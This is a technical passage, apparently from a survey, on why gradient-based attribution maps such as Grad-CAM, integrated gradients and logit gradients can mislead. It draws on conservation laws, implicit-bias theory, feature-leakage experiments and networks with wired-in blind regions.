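*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM, a method that computes heat maps from gradients at an inner layer of the network. The drawback of using probabilities is that they barely respond to the input when the network is confident. In the example, the gradient of p₁ at x₁ = 5 is about (0.0001, 0). *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally recommends probabilities, but because of this drawback it makes an exception for Grad-CAM, for which logits may work better. It also suggests log p_c as a third option, which removes g as well, though its gradient still shrinks as p_c approaches 1.

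A logit difference avoids both problems. It equals log(p_c/p_k), so the probabilities determine it completely, and its gradient doesn't automatically shrink with confidence. But the user has to choose the second class, k, and the explanation then describes why the network favours c over k.

### What gradient descent does to the shared term

The last layer of a classifier computes z_c = w_c · h + b_c, where h is the output of the layer before it and w_c is the weight vector for class c. For one training example with correct class t, the loss is −log p_t. Let y_c be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then

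∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c, and so ∂L/∂w_c = (p_c − y_c) h

Both the p_c and the y_c sum to 1 over the classes, which gives

Σ_c ∂L/∂w_c = (1 − 1) h = 0

This is true of every example, and so of every batch. Gradient descent therefore changes the individual w_c but not their sum, which keeps its initial value throughout training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive this for language models and show that it still holds when gradient descent uses momentum. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive it from a general theorem that symmetries of the loss lead to quantities that stay constant during training. A softmax layer with m inputs has m such sums, one per input, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that the layer has no other independent conserved quantities.

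Let μ be the average of the w_c. The average logit is μ · h(x) plus a constant, so μ · h(x) is the shared term g. In the example, the two weight vectors (1, 5) and (−1, 5) sum to (0, 10). Plain gradient descent can't have produced that 10, so it must have come from the initial weights.

Subtracting μ from every w_c also leaves the gradients for all the earlier layers unchanged, as Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. So if two networks start identical except for μ, plain gradient descent gives them the same probabilities at every step of training. Their logit gradients can still differ at the end, because the training data doesn't affect the difference in μ.

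How much this matters depends on the size of μ. If the initial weights are independent with mean zero, μ is about 1/√C times as long as a typical w_c, where C is the number of classes. That is 71% for two classes, 10% for 100 and 3% for 1,000. Training usually increases the differences between the w_c but doesn't change μ. With plain gradient descent and many classes, the shared term is therefore probably minor, and a classifier as bad as the example would need an unusual initialization.

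Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks the sum. It multiplies all weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. The loss doesn't change the sum, so after T steps the sum is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial value. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, where the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. With a step size of 0.1, 90% of the sum remains after 10,000 steps if λ = 0.0001, but less than 1% remains if λ = 0.005.

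Most developers of language models use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and the divisors differ between classes, so the updates no longer cancel. Whenever a token isn't the correct next one, its update points along −h. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam scales up their updates, which together push μ away from zero.

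Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the length of μ was 0.40 to 0.82 times the average length of a token vector in models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters trained with Adam. The ratio was only 0.01 to 0.02 in 125-million-parameter models whose token vectors they trained by gradient descent with momentum. (These models use the same vectors for input and output, so the conservation law isn't exact for them.) Stollenwerk and colleagues found that weight decay of a common strength didn't prevent large shifts of μ at high learning rates. A long μ doesn't necessarily mean that a logit gradient is mostly irrelevant, because that also depends on how μ · h(x) varies with the input. But we can't assume that the shared term is small in models trained with Adam.

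This problem is easy to check for. If only the softmax follows the last layer and μ is zero, the logits share only a constant, so the probabilities fully determine the logits' gradients. The check guarantees only this very narrow property. If μ isn't zero, one can explain a logit difference instead, or subtract μ from every w_c. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract it after every training step to prevent rounding errors, but for explanations it is enough to subtract it once after training, from a copy of the output weights.

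### Why logit gradients look structured

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that the heat maps of ordinary classifiers often resemble the object in the image. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose treating exp(z_c(x)) as proportional to the joint probability of the image x and the class c. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax class probabilities, and ∇z_c is the gradient of log p(x | c), which points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class c. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes which images count as typical but not how the network classifies them.

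They hypothesize that gradients look structured because this implicit distribution is close to the true distribution of images in each class, even though the loss doesn't require it. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an added penalty, score matching, which brings the gradient of the implicit log-density closer to that of the real data. Another had a penalty meant to do the opposite, and a third had a penalty on the length of the gradient. To judge the implicit distributions, they altered random images to increase a class's logit, then counted how often a separately trained classifier assigned the results to that class.

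| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean pixel value and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and their heat maps also looked cleaner. The network with anti-score-matching kept the least accuracy.

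These experiments show that one can change the structure of gradients a lot with a modest loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the implicit distribution is the cause. The penalty on gradient length has nothing to do with the distribution of images, yet it gave the best generated images of the four. The score-matching formula also penalises long gradients, so smoothness alone might explain both results. The ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training aligns the two distributions. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would align them, and suggest that gradient descent may implicitly penalise long gradients.

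Another test used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better for this than the ordinary network's own. A map from a different network can do well on this test by locating the object, which all four networks presumably rely on. So the test doesn't show that the cleaner maps are more faithful to the networks they come from.

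The conservation law may explain part of the puzzle more simply. Srinivas and Fleuret trained their networks by gradient descent with momentum, which changes μ only through weight decay, and with 100 classes μ starts out small. The logit gradients then come mostly from the differences between classes, which the loss constrains. This explains why the gradients aren't arbitrary, but not why they resemble objects.

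Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients if possible. This is sensible for single logits, but the argument about g doesn't apply to logit differences.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Consider the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the loss ½(f(x) − x₁)², and suppose that x₂ = 0 in all the training data. The gradient of the loss for one example is

((w₁ − 1)x₁², 0)

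The second entry is zero because it contains the factor x₂. If the initial weights are (0, 0.5), gradient descent ends at (1, 0.5). The model makes no errors on the data, but its input gradient gives a score of 0.5 to a feature that never varied. If w₂ had started at −0.5, the score would have been −0.5.

The same thing happens when two features always vary together. Suppose the two sensors from the section on impossibility theorems always agree, so that x₁ = x₂, and the target is their common reading. Both weights then get the same update, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. Gradient descent takes the weights (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0.4) and the weights (0, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6). These are the weights of f and f′, which rank the two sensors in opposite orders, and only the random initialization determines which function we get.

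Weight decay helps here too. In the first example it multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ at every step, so w₂ tends to zero, though w₁ ends up slightly below 1. But w₂ can take much longer to shrink than the model takes to fit the data. If x₁² averages 1, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, w₁ is very close to its final value of 0.99 after 100 steps, while w₂ is still 0.45 and takes about 5,000 steps to fall below 0.004. If training stops when the loss stops falling, most of w₂ therefore remains. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives the same behaviour for linear models with momentum and notes that components like w₂ never shrink to zero without weight decay.

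ReLU networks behave similarly. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input x. If all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P, so do the updates, and the part of the unit's weight vector orthogonal to P stays at its initial value. Within P, the data constrain the weights, and gradient descent is further biased toward certain solutions, such as those with large margins.

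Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the effect on the input gradient. Their networks have d inputs and m hidden units, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. Suppose that ℓ of the d dimensions are orthogonal to P, and that k of the hidden units are active at the input x. With a standard initialization, the part of the input gradient orthogonal to P has a length of at least

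√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and the data occupy half the dimensions, the bound is 0.35, regardless of how many inputs there are or how long training lasts.

Starting from smaller weights reduces this part of the gradient proportionally, and weight decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)^T. Melamed and colleagues also ran experiments with three-layer networks, including one on MNIST images of handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When the first layer started with smaller weights, changing the network's classification required larger changes orthogonal to the data subspace, but changes of almost the same size within it.

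Real data don't lie exactly in a linear subspace. For MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other directions account for the remaining 5%. In the linear example, if x₂ varied independently of x₁ with a small variance v, training would multiply w₂ by about 1 − ηv per step. With v = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, about 90% of the initial weight would remain after 10,000 steps. Slight variation in the data therefore removes the problem only if training runs long enough.

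The argument also fails for curved data manifolds. The realistic directions then differ from one input to the next, and the training inputs together may span the whole space, in which case the weights get updates in every direction. Melamed and colleagues state this case as an open problem. Convolutional networks also need a separate analysis. They apply the same weights at every position of the image, so a corner pixel that is always black has no weights of its own that training could leave unchanged.

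### Whether such a gradient is unfaithful

The gradient (1, 0.5) exactly describes the function f(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂. If x₂ is a sensor that has always read 0 but breaks and starts to read 1, the output will rise by 0.5. An explanation that left out x₂ would hide this. Melamed and colleagues prove that if ℓ is much larger than the number of hidden units, then with high probability there is a single direction, orthogonal to all the data, in which a step of suitable size changes the classification of any given input in P. They also prove that when the data leave a constant fraction of the dimensions empty and enough hidden units are active, the step needed for the training examples nearest the decision boundary is much shorter than the input.

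On realistic inputs, however, x₂ is always 0 and the model is indistinguishable from f(x) = x₁. Its behaviour there gives no reason to prefer a score of 0.5 for x₂ over 0 or −3, and it would be wrong to conclude that x₂ contributed to these predictions. For claims about realistic inputs, it makes sense to project the gradient onto P, which gives (1, 0). Integrated gradients with a realistic baseline such as (0, 0) also give x₂ a score of 0 at the input (1, 0), while the unrealistic baseline (0, 1) gives it −0.5.

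So the gradient is faithful over all inputs, but it misleads people who take it as an account of predictions on the data manifold. Most people probably read a heat map that way, and the map doesn't show which part of the gradient lies off the manifold. Training a network to be robust off the manifold would make the distinction less important. The term 5x₂ in the two-logit classifier is a worse problem, because changing x₂ doesn't affect the probabilities at any input, realistic or not.

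### Constant shifts of the input

The encoding of the data can also change an explanation without changing any prediction. Pixels might run from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on MNIST with the first encoding and then built a second network for the other one. If every input shifts by a constant vector m, subtracting w · m from the bias of each first-layer unit, where w is the unit's weight vector, cancels the shift. The two networks make the same prediction for every image, with 98.3% accuracy, and their input gradients are identical.

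But integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives different results for the two encodings. For a network with a single input pixel and f(x) = x, a white pixel scores 1 and a black one scores 0. In the second encoding the same network is f(x) = x + 1, so a white pixel, now encoded as 0, scores 0, and a black one scores −1. MNIST digits are white on black, so the scores move from the digit to the background. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, has the same effect.

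The two sets of scores compare the input with different images, since a baseline of zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues regard the disagreement as a failure of reliability, but the maps agreed when they used a black image in both. They also show that adding a pattern, such as a chequered box, makes the maps disagree even with their black baseline, which fills the image with the smallest pixel value in the data. But integrated gradients stay the same under every constant shift if the baseline shifts by the same m as the input. So people should describe a baseline by the image it shows, since zero can represent different images in different encodings.

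Kindermans and colleagues built the second network by adjusting the biases of the first. If a developer instead trains the second network from scratch on the other encoding, even the plain gradient can change. If the linear model from before has a bias b and starts from w = (0, 0.5) and b = 0, and x₁ averages zero, then training on data with x₂ = 0 again ends at w = (1, 0.5). If the same constant feature is encoded as x₂ = −1, the updates to w₂ and b are always equal and opposite, so w₂ + b stays at 0.5. Fitting the data requires w₂ = b, so both end at 0.25 and the input gradient is (1, 0.25). Two developers who encoded the same data differently, but had the same initial weights and final predictions, would therefore report different scores for a feature that never varied.

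## What theory says about the networks gradient descent reaches

Even when the data affect every weight, many different networks can fit the same training examples. In a few simple cases, mathematicians have worked out which of these networks gradient descent reaches, and this sometimes also determines what the input gradient looks like. In one case, ordinary training leads to a network whose input gradient marks five features when the input contains only one of them.

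### Maximum-margin solutions

A linear classifier f(x) = w · x can be trained on labels y = ±1 with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is the softmax loss for two classes. If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling it lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent makes the weights grow forever. The margin of a direction is the smallest value of y f(x) over the training examples when w has length 1. Soudry and colleagues and Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2018 that the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin, as Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*.

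The limit doesn't depend on the initial weights, but the explanation still can, because convergence can be very slow. Suppose again that two sensors always agree, with the input (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other. The direction with the largest margin gives both sensors the same weight. During training, the difference between their weights stays fixed, as before, while the sum grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. Starting from (0.2, 0) with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches about (1.6, 1.4) after 100 steps and (6.2, 6.0) after a million. The first sensor still ranks higher, only because it started with a larger weight.

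For neural networks, the corresponding result is weaker. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α. For example, consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias on the output:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_j · x + b_j)

Doubling all its weights and biases multiplies the output by four. Lyu and Li (2020) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a theorem about homogeneous ReLU networks, which Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) restate in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. It covers two-class problems with the logistic or exponential loss, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the average loss over the n training examples ever falls below 1/n, the direction of the weights θ converges to a first-order stationary point of this problem:

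minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The theorem makes no assumption about the initial weights, the data or the size of the network. However, a first-order stationary point guarantees only that no small change to the weights improves the margin to first order. That is enough to give the largest margin for a linear classifier, but not for a ReLU network, which may have many stationary points with different margins.

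The conditions for a stationary point still tell us something about explanations. In a network with one hidden layer, they require the weights and bias of each unit to satisfy

w_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i v_j x_i and b_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i v_j

where both sums run over the training examples on which the unit is active. The numbers λ_i are never negative, and they are zero for any example with y_i f(x_i) above 1. The input gradient at x is the sum of v_j w_j over the units active at x, so substituting for w_j gives

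∇f(x) = Σ_i λ_i y_i a_i(x) x_i

Here a_i(x) is the sum of v_j² over the units active on both x and x_i. In the limit, the gradient heat map for an image x is therefore a weighted sum of training images. A training image x_i contributes if λ_i is positive and at least one unit is active on both x and x_i.

### One feature present, five highlighted

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, study a data set where this causes trouble. Each input has ten coordinates and equals y·e_j, where y = ±1 is the label, j is one of the first five coordinates, and e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. So only one coordinate is non-zero, and its sign is the label. Two functions that fit these data are

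f₁(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

f₂(x) = Σ_i 2[ReLU(x_i − 0.5) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.5)], with i from 1 to 5

Both f₁ and f₂ return exactly y on every input in the data, so they have the same loss. But at e₁, the gradient of f₁ is 1 in each of the first five coordinates, while the gradient of f₂ is 2 in x₁ and zero in every other coordinate. The gradient of f₁ highlights features that matter for other inputs but not for the one being explained, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage.

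The two functions need weights of very different sizes. Let s be the sum of the first five coordinates. On these data, two hidden units can reproduce f₁, as ½ReLU(1 + s) − ½ReLU(1 − s). A unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the function. With the scaling that minimizes the sum of the squares of all the weights and biases, that sum is about 4.9 for f₁ and about 44.7 for the ten units of f₂. For the same sum, f₁ therefore has about nine times the margin of f₂.

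Gradient flow can't converge to f₂, however many hidden units the network has, because f₂ violates the stationarity conditions. Its unit ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) is active on e₁ and no other input in the data, so the sums for its weights and bias contain only one term each. The weight vector must then be c·e₁ and the bias must be c, for some positive c. But the bias in f₂ is negative, and a unit with a positive bias would also be active on e₂. The same contradiction rules out any other network of this type whose gradient at e₁ marks x₁ alone, since its units active on e₁ would also have to be inactive on the examples for other coordinates.

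Shah and colleagues prove a theorem for a noisier version of these data. Each input has d blocks, and every block contains random noise of length at most η. A random block in the first half also contains the signal y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. The second half never contains a signal. They let the number of hidden units go to infinity, so that the network becomes a probability distribution over units. Chizat and Bach (2020) had shown that if gradient descent converges in that setting, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin.

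Shah and colleagues prove that if η < 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero length on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. This gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never matter, but it doesn't show which of the others contains the signal.

Few theorems connect ordinary training to the content of an explanation, and this one assumes that training converges and that an infinitely wide network trains on the whole distribution instead of a finite sample. It also shows only that some maximum-margin classifier leaks, which leaves open whether every classifier with that margin does. The argument from stationarity settles this question for the ten-coordinate data without noise, but it doesn't show that the five scores are equal. The noise in the theorem is also tiny, with a length below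 0.01 when there are ten blocks.

Finite-width networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-coordinate data. The networks made no errors on test data, and their gradients gave equal weight to all five coordinates. Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which alters each training input, within a fixed budget, to make the loss as large as possible. With a budget of 0.35 per coordinate, the gradients picked out the single correct coordinate. This makes sense because a change of 0.2 per coordinate is enough to bring f₁ to zero, whereas f₂ withstands any change below 0.5. But proving that adversarial training avoids leakage would require a conjecture that the researchers couldn't prove.

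The leaking gradient still correctly describes f₁, but it misleads anyone asking why e₁ got the label +1, because x₂ to x₅ are zero and add nothing to the output. For that question, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the correct attribution in this example, with a score of 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other coordinate.

### The same failure in images

That example is easy for integrated gradients because the irrelevant coordinates equal the baseline. The irrelevant parts of most images aren't blank, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set of images that each consist of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or bottom.

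After training, a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Blanking out the whole block containing the pattern almost never changed a prediction, yet the gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

If gradients highlight the pattern in BlockMNIST because other images have the digit in the opposite position, they should stop doing so when the position is fixed. In BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always at the top, the gradients of both kinds of network highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. The pattern is the same in both data sets, so the pattern alone can't explain the highlighting in BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

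Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top were only about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, so the ResNet could evidently use the digit's position, even though convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position.

Random initialization is another possible cause, because it can leave permanent traces in the gradient. Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after training on four ordinary image data sets. After training, the gradients were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with the initial ones. Initialization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gradient, though small traces could remain in directions that the data never constrain.

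Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods also highlighted the pattern in BlockMNIST. Integrated gradients probably did so because the pattern's pixels differ from the baseline, so the factor x_i − x′_i no longer removes them. Another of these methods, occlusion, covers small patches of the image and records how the class score changes. It can highlight the pattern even though blanking out the pattern leaves nearly all predictions unchanged, because the score can change without changing the predicted class. The heat map doesn't show whether the change in score was large enough to matter.

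BlockMNIST is good evidence of accidental failure because its designers knew which block mattered, and changing one property of the data made the problem disappear. The cause also seems fairly common, since objects in ordinary photographs appear in different places too.

### A test on ordinary photographs

For ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relies on, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test, DiffROAR. They trained a network and ranked each image's pixels by the size of their gradients. Then they made two data sets, one that kept only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that kept only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They trained a new network on each and scored the ranking by subtracting the bottom-k% accuracy from the top-k% accuracy. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients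 were more useful for predicting the label than those with the largest.

| Data and network | Score after ordinary training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), fully connected | Positive | Positive, and higher by roughly 10–30 points at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), fully connected | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
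| ImageNet-10 (larger photographs), ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

Three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5%, 2% and 1% at k = 20% after ordinary training, and about 15% after adversarial training. Shah and colleagues got similar results when they used the gradient of the loss instead of the logit, and when they changed the retraining settings.

The test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, a serious weakness that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The score measures how well some network can predict the label from the remaining pixels, but the original network might have relied on different ones. The removed pixels also vary from image to image, so the shape of the gaps may reveal the class. And if many pixels contain the same information, no ranking can do well, however faithful it is. I therefore give the negative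 scores less weight than the BlockMNIST results. They show that large gradients are a poor guide to where the useful pixels are, but not that leakage is the cause.

### Networks that respond to every cluster

Frei and colleagues' results apply to every stationary point and don't require infinite width or a maximum margin. They assume that the data form k clusters in d dimensions and that all examples in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres are √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. The results also require at least k(ln d)² training examples, and few enough clusters that the small overlaps between them remain small when added together.

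When d is large, every stationary point classifies almost all new examples correctly, with high probability over the choice of training data. This is true for any number of hidden units, so even a network with far more weights than examples doesn't overfit harmfully. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a step of order √(d/k) changes the classification of almost any new example. This is much shorter than the distance between clusters, which is of order √d. The step's direction is the same for every example, apart from its sign, and for every network at a stationary point.

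Frei and colleagues construct a more robust network for the same data, with a single hidden unit per cluster and a negative bias on each unit, much like f₂. Changing its classification of a typical example takes a step longer than √d/8. Gradient flow doesn't converge to such a network when k is large, even if the trained network has enough hidden units to represent it.

These results imply that, when there are many clusters, the network's gradient must point substantially in the directions of clusters other than the example's own somewhere along the short step. The step combines the directions of all k clusters equally, so it moves the example along its own cluster's direction by only about 1/k of the distance to that cluster's centre. When k is large, the change in classification must therefore come almost entirely from the other clusters' directions.

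This doesn't quite prove that the gradient at the example itself has components along other clusters' directions. But Frei and colleagues describe the trained networks as sensitive to all k cluster directions, like the linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label. With 100 clusters, the component of that classifier's gradient along the example's own cluster is only a tenth as long as the whole gradient. In the robust network, only one unit is typically active, so the gradient points only along the example's own cluster.

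In this setting, the implicit bias that makes the network generalise also makes it respond to features that the example doesn't have, so good accuracy on new data is not evidence against leakage.

### Guarantees that explanations are stable

There are also positive theorems about explanations of trained networks, but they concern stability. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, ask how much a gradient map depends on the particular sample of training data. They compare the map from one training run with the average map over all possible training sets of the same size, and bound how much this difference can change in expectation when one training example changes. For T steps of stochastic gradient descent on n examples, with a step size of at most c/t at step t, their bound for the input gradient is

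(1 + βc)/(n − 1) · (2cL)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) · Γ

L limits how steeply the loss changes with the weights, β limits how quickly that slope changes, and Γ depends mainly on the size of the weights in each layer. The map becomes more stable with more training data but can become less stable with more training steps. Smoothing the map with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, as in SmoothGrad, multiplies the bound by a factor that approaches zero as σ grows.

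Unlike the theorems about function classes, this one uses the training algorithm, but its assumptions are demanding. With n = 50,000 and T = 1,000,000, the part of the bound that depends on n and T is about 0.02 if βc = 1 and about 5 if βc = 9. The available upper bounds on β grow quickly with the size of the weights, so c may have to be extremely small to keep βc low. Ordinary ReLU networks also have no finite β, because a ReLU's slope jumps where the unit switches on. Ye and Farnia avoid this problem by assuming a smooth activation function or by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights.

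In their experiments, maps varied a lot between networks trained on different data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels for the same test images. Of the pixels in at least one network's top 500, on average only 6% were in both, rising to 12% with smoothing. Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, also trained networks on separate parts of a data set. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between maps was 0.37 when the data was split into two parts and 0.28 when it was split into sixteen. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.03.

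Choi and Farnia also prove a bound that applies to every network with weights of limited size, however it was trained. The bound compares the error of a network's map on training data with its error on test data, where error is the distance from the map of the best possible network in the class. That best network's own gradient could leak, so a map with zero error could still misrepresent which features produced the prediction.

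Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, study what changes when a company updates a model with slightly different data. Stronger weight decay lowers their bound on the change in the weights, but the bound assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and has a unique minimum. For networks that predict life expectancy from national statistics, the average change in the gradient after an update was 0.201 without weight decay and 0.010 with strong weight decay. Part of this reduction may be an artefact, because weight decay also tends to shrink the gradients.

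An explanation can be stable without being faithful. Shah and colleagues point out that a map that is the same for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative about the network. In a less artificial example, the ten-coordinate data, ordinary training always produces a gradient that marks all five coordinates, so retraining from a different initialization would only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. Conversely, if a network changes a lot when retrained, its faithful explanations must change too.

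Ye and Farnia measure fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed gradient map, and they show that heavier smoothing can lower it. But if the gradient itself leaks, staying close to it doesn't make the smoothed map faithful.

### What a general theorem would need

A general guarantee would have to identify the network that training reaches, or at least the properties that determine its explanations. This is difficult even for a single ReLU unit trained with squared error, according to a result by Vardi and Shamir (2021) that Lai and colleagues describe. While such a unit is active, its input gradient is its weight vector, so no neural network has a simpler explanation. Yet Vardi and Shamir found an example with three training points in three dimensions that rules out any general description of which solution gradient descent reaches, even assuming that it fits the data. They could guarantee only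 that the final weights are at most twice as far from the initial weights as the nearest solution is, which constrains their direction only weakly.

Lai and colleagues prove that, on random data with very many dimensions, gradient descent brings networks with one or two ReLU units close to the smallest weights that minimise the loss. For n examples in d dimensions, if every direction of the data has a variance of 1, the remaining distance is on the order of √(n/d). With 100 examples and a million dimensions, that is around 0.01, up to a constant. But the theorem requires d to be larger than n². MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and the theorem would require more than 3.6 billion pixels per image.

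The theorem about stationary points covers deep networks if they are homogeneous, but adding an output bias or a ResNet's shortcut connections breaks this property. Frei and colleagues mention an extension to a somewhat broader family. Even where the theorem applies, the simple formula for the gradient holds only for networks with one hidden layer, and different initial weights may lead to different stationary points. In theory, infinite width makes the largest margin easier to reach, but a real network may not reach it.

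Theory can predict much more about networks that are extremely wide and scaled so that each weight hardly moves during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed random features, so theorists can calculate the result of training directly. But its hidden units learn almost nothing, so this setting leaves out the learned features that people want explanations to reveal.

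The training procedure also matters. Most of these theorems are about gradient flow, and those about discrete steps, including those of Lai and colleagues, require the steps to be small. They also describe plain gradient descent, while many developers use Adam. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on the input (2, 1) for one class and (−2, −1) for the other, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), which has the largest margin. Adam rescales the updates so that both weights grow equally, in the direction (1, 1). Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, but only the first one's input gradient ranks x₁ above x₂.

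The structure of real data may be the hardest obstacle. Shah and colleagues relied on knowing which blocks could contain the signal to prove that the gradient leaks, and Frei and colleagues specified the clusters in advance. BlockMNIST and BlockMNIST-Top contain the same digits and patterns, but the gradients are misleading for only one of them, so a theorem would have to account for where the digits appear to explain the difference. Nobody has a precise enough description of photographs or text for such a proof, and anyone who had one would already know much of what people use explanations to find out.

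## Experiments on ordinarily trained networks whose correct explanation is known

Researchers can rarely predict from theory which network gradient descent will reach, but they can train one and examine it. Since nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network, they fix part of that explanation before training. They can wire the network so that some inputs have no path to the output, or design the data so that the network must rely on a particular feature to do well, as in BlockMNIST. They then train the network in the usual way and check whether post-hoc explanations of it contradict the part they fixed.

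### Pixels that cannot reach the output

Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Each filter in that layer produces an activation map, a small grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Let B^(v) be the map of filter v, and let α_v be the gradient of the class score with respect to B^(v), averaged over all positions in the map. The heat map is

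ReLU(Σ_v α_v B^(v))

Grad-CAM gives each map a single weight for all its positions, although later layers may treat those positions differently. Suppose there is only one map, with an activation of 2 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the class score equals the top activation. The gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so the weight α is their average, 1/2. Grad-CAM then gives the top a score of 1 and the bottom a score of 1.5, which makes the heat map brighter at the bottom even though the bottom has no effect on the class score.

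Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced this failure in a realistic network. They removed VGG-16's last pooling step and fixed at zero the weights connecting the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in each final map to the later layers. Convolutions mix neighbouring pixels, so part of the image behind those rows can still influence the output, but the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) cannot. They trained this network on ImageNet by stochastic gradient descent, with no term for explanations in the loss. It classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the fixed zeros.

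They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one of them in the invisible strip. Some were spliced photographs and others came from a generative model. For each heat map, they divided the length of the vector of scores in the strip by the length of the vector of scores for the whole image. A uniform map would score 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the spliced images and 21.6% on the generated ones, according to *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 summary of the same work. Six related methods averaged between 18.5% and 55.8%. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by an average gradient, scored 0.0%. In the two-position example, it gives the top position a score of 2 and the bottom position a score of 0.

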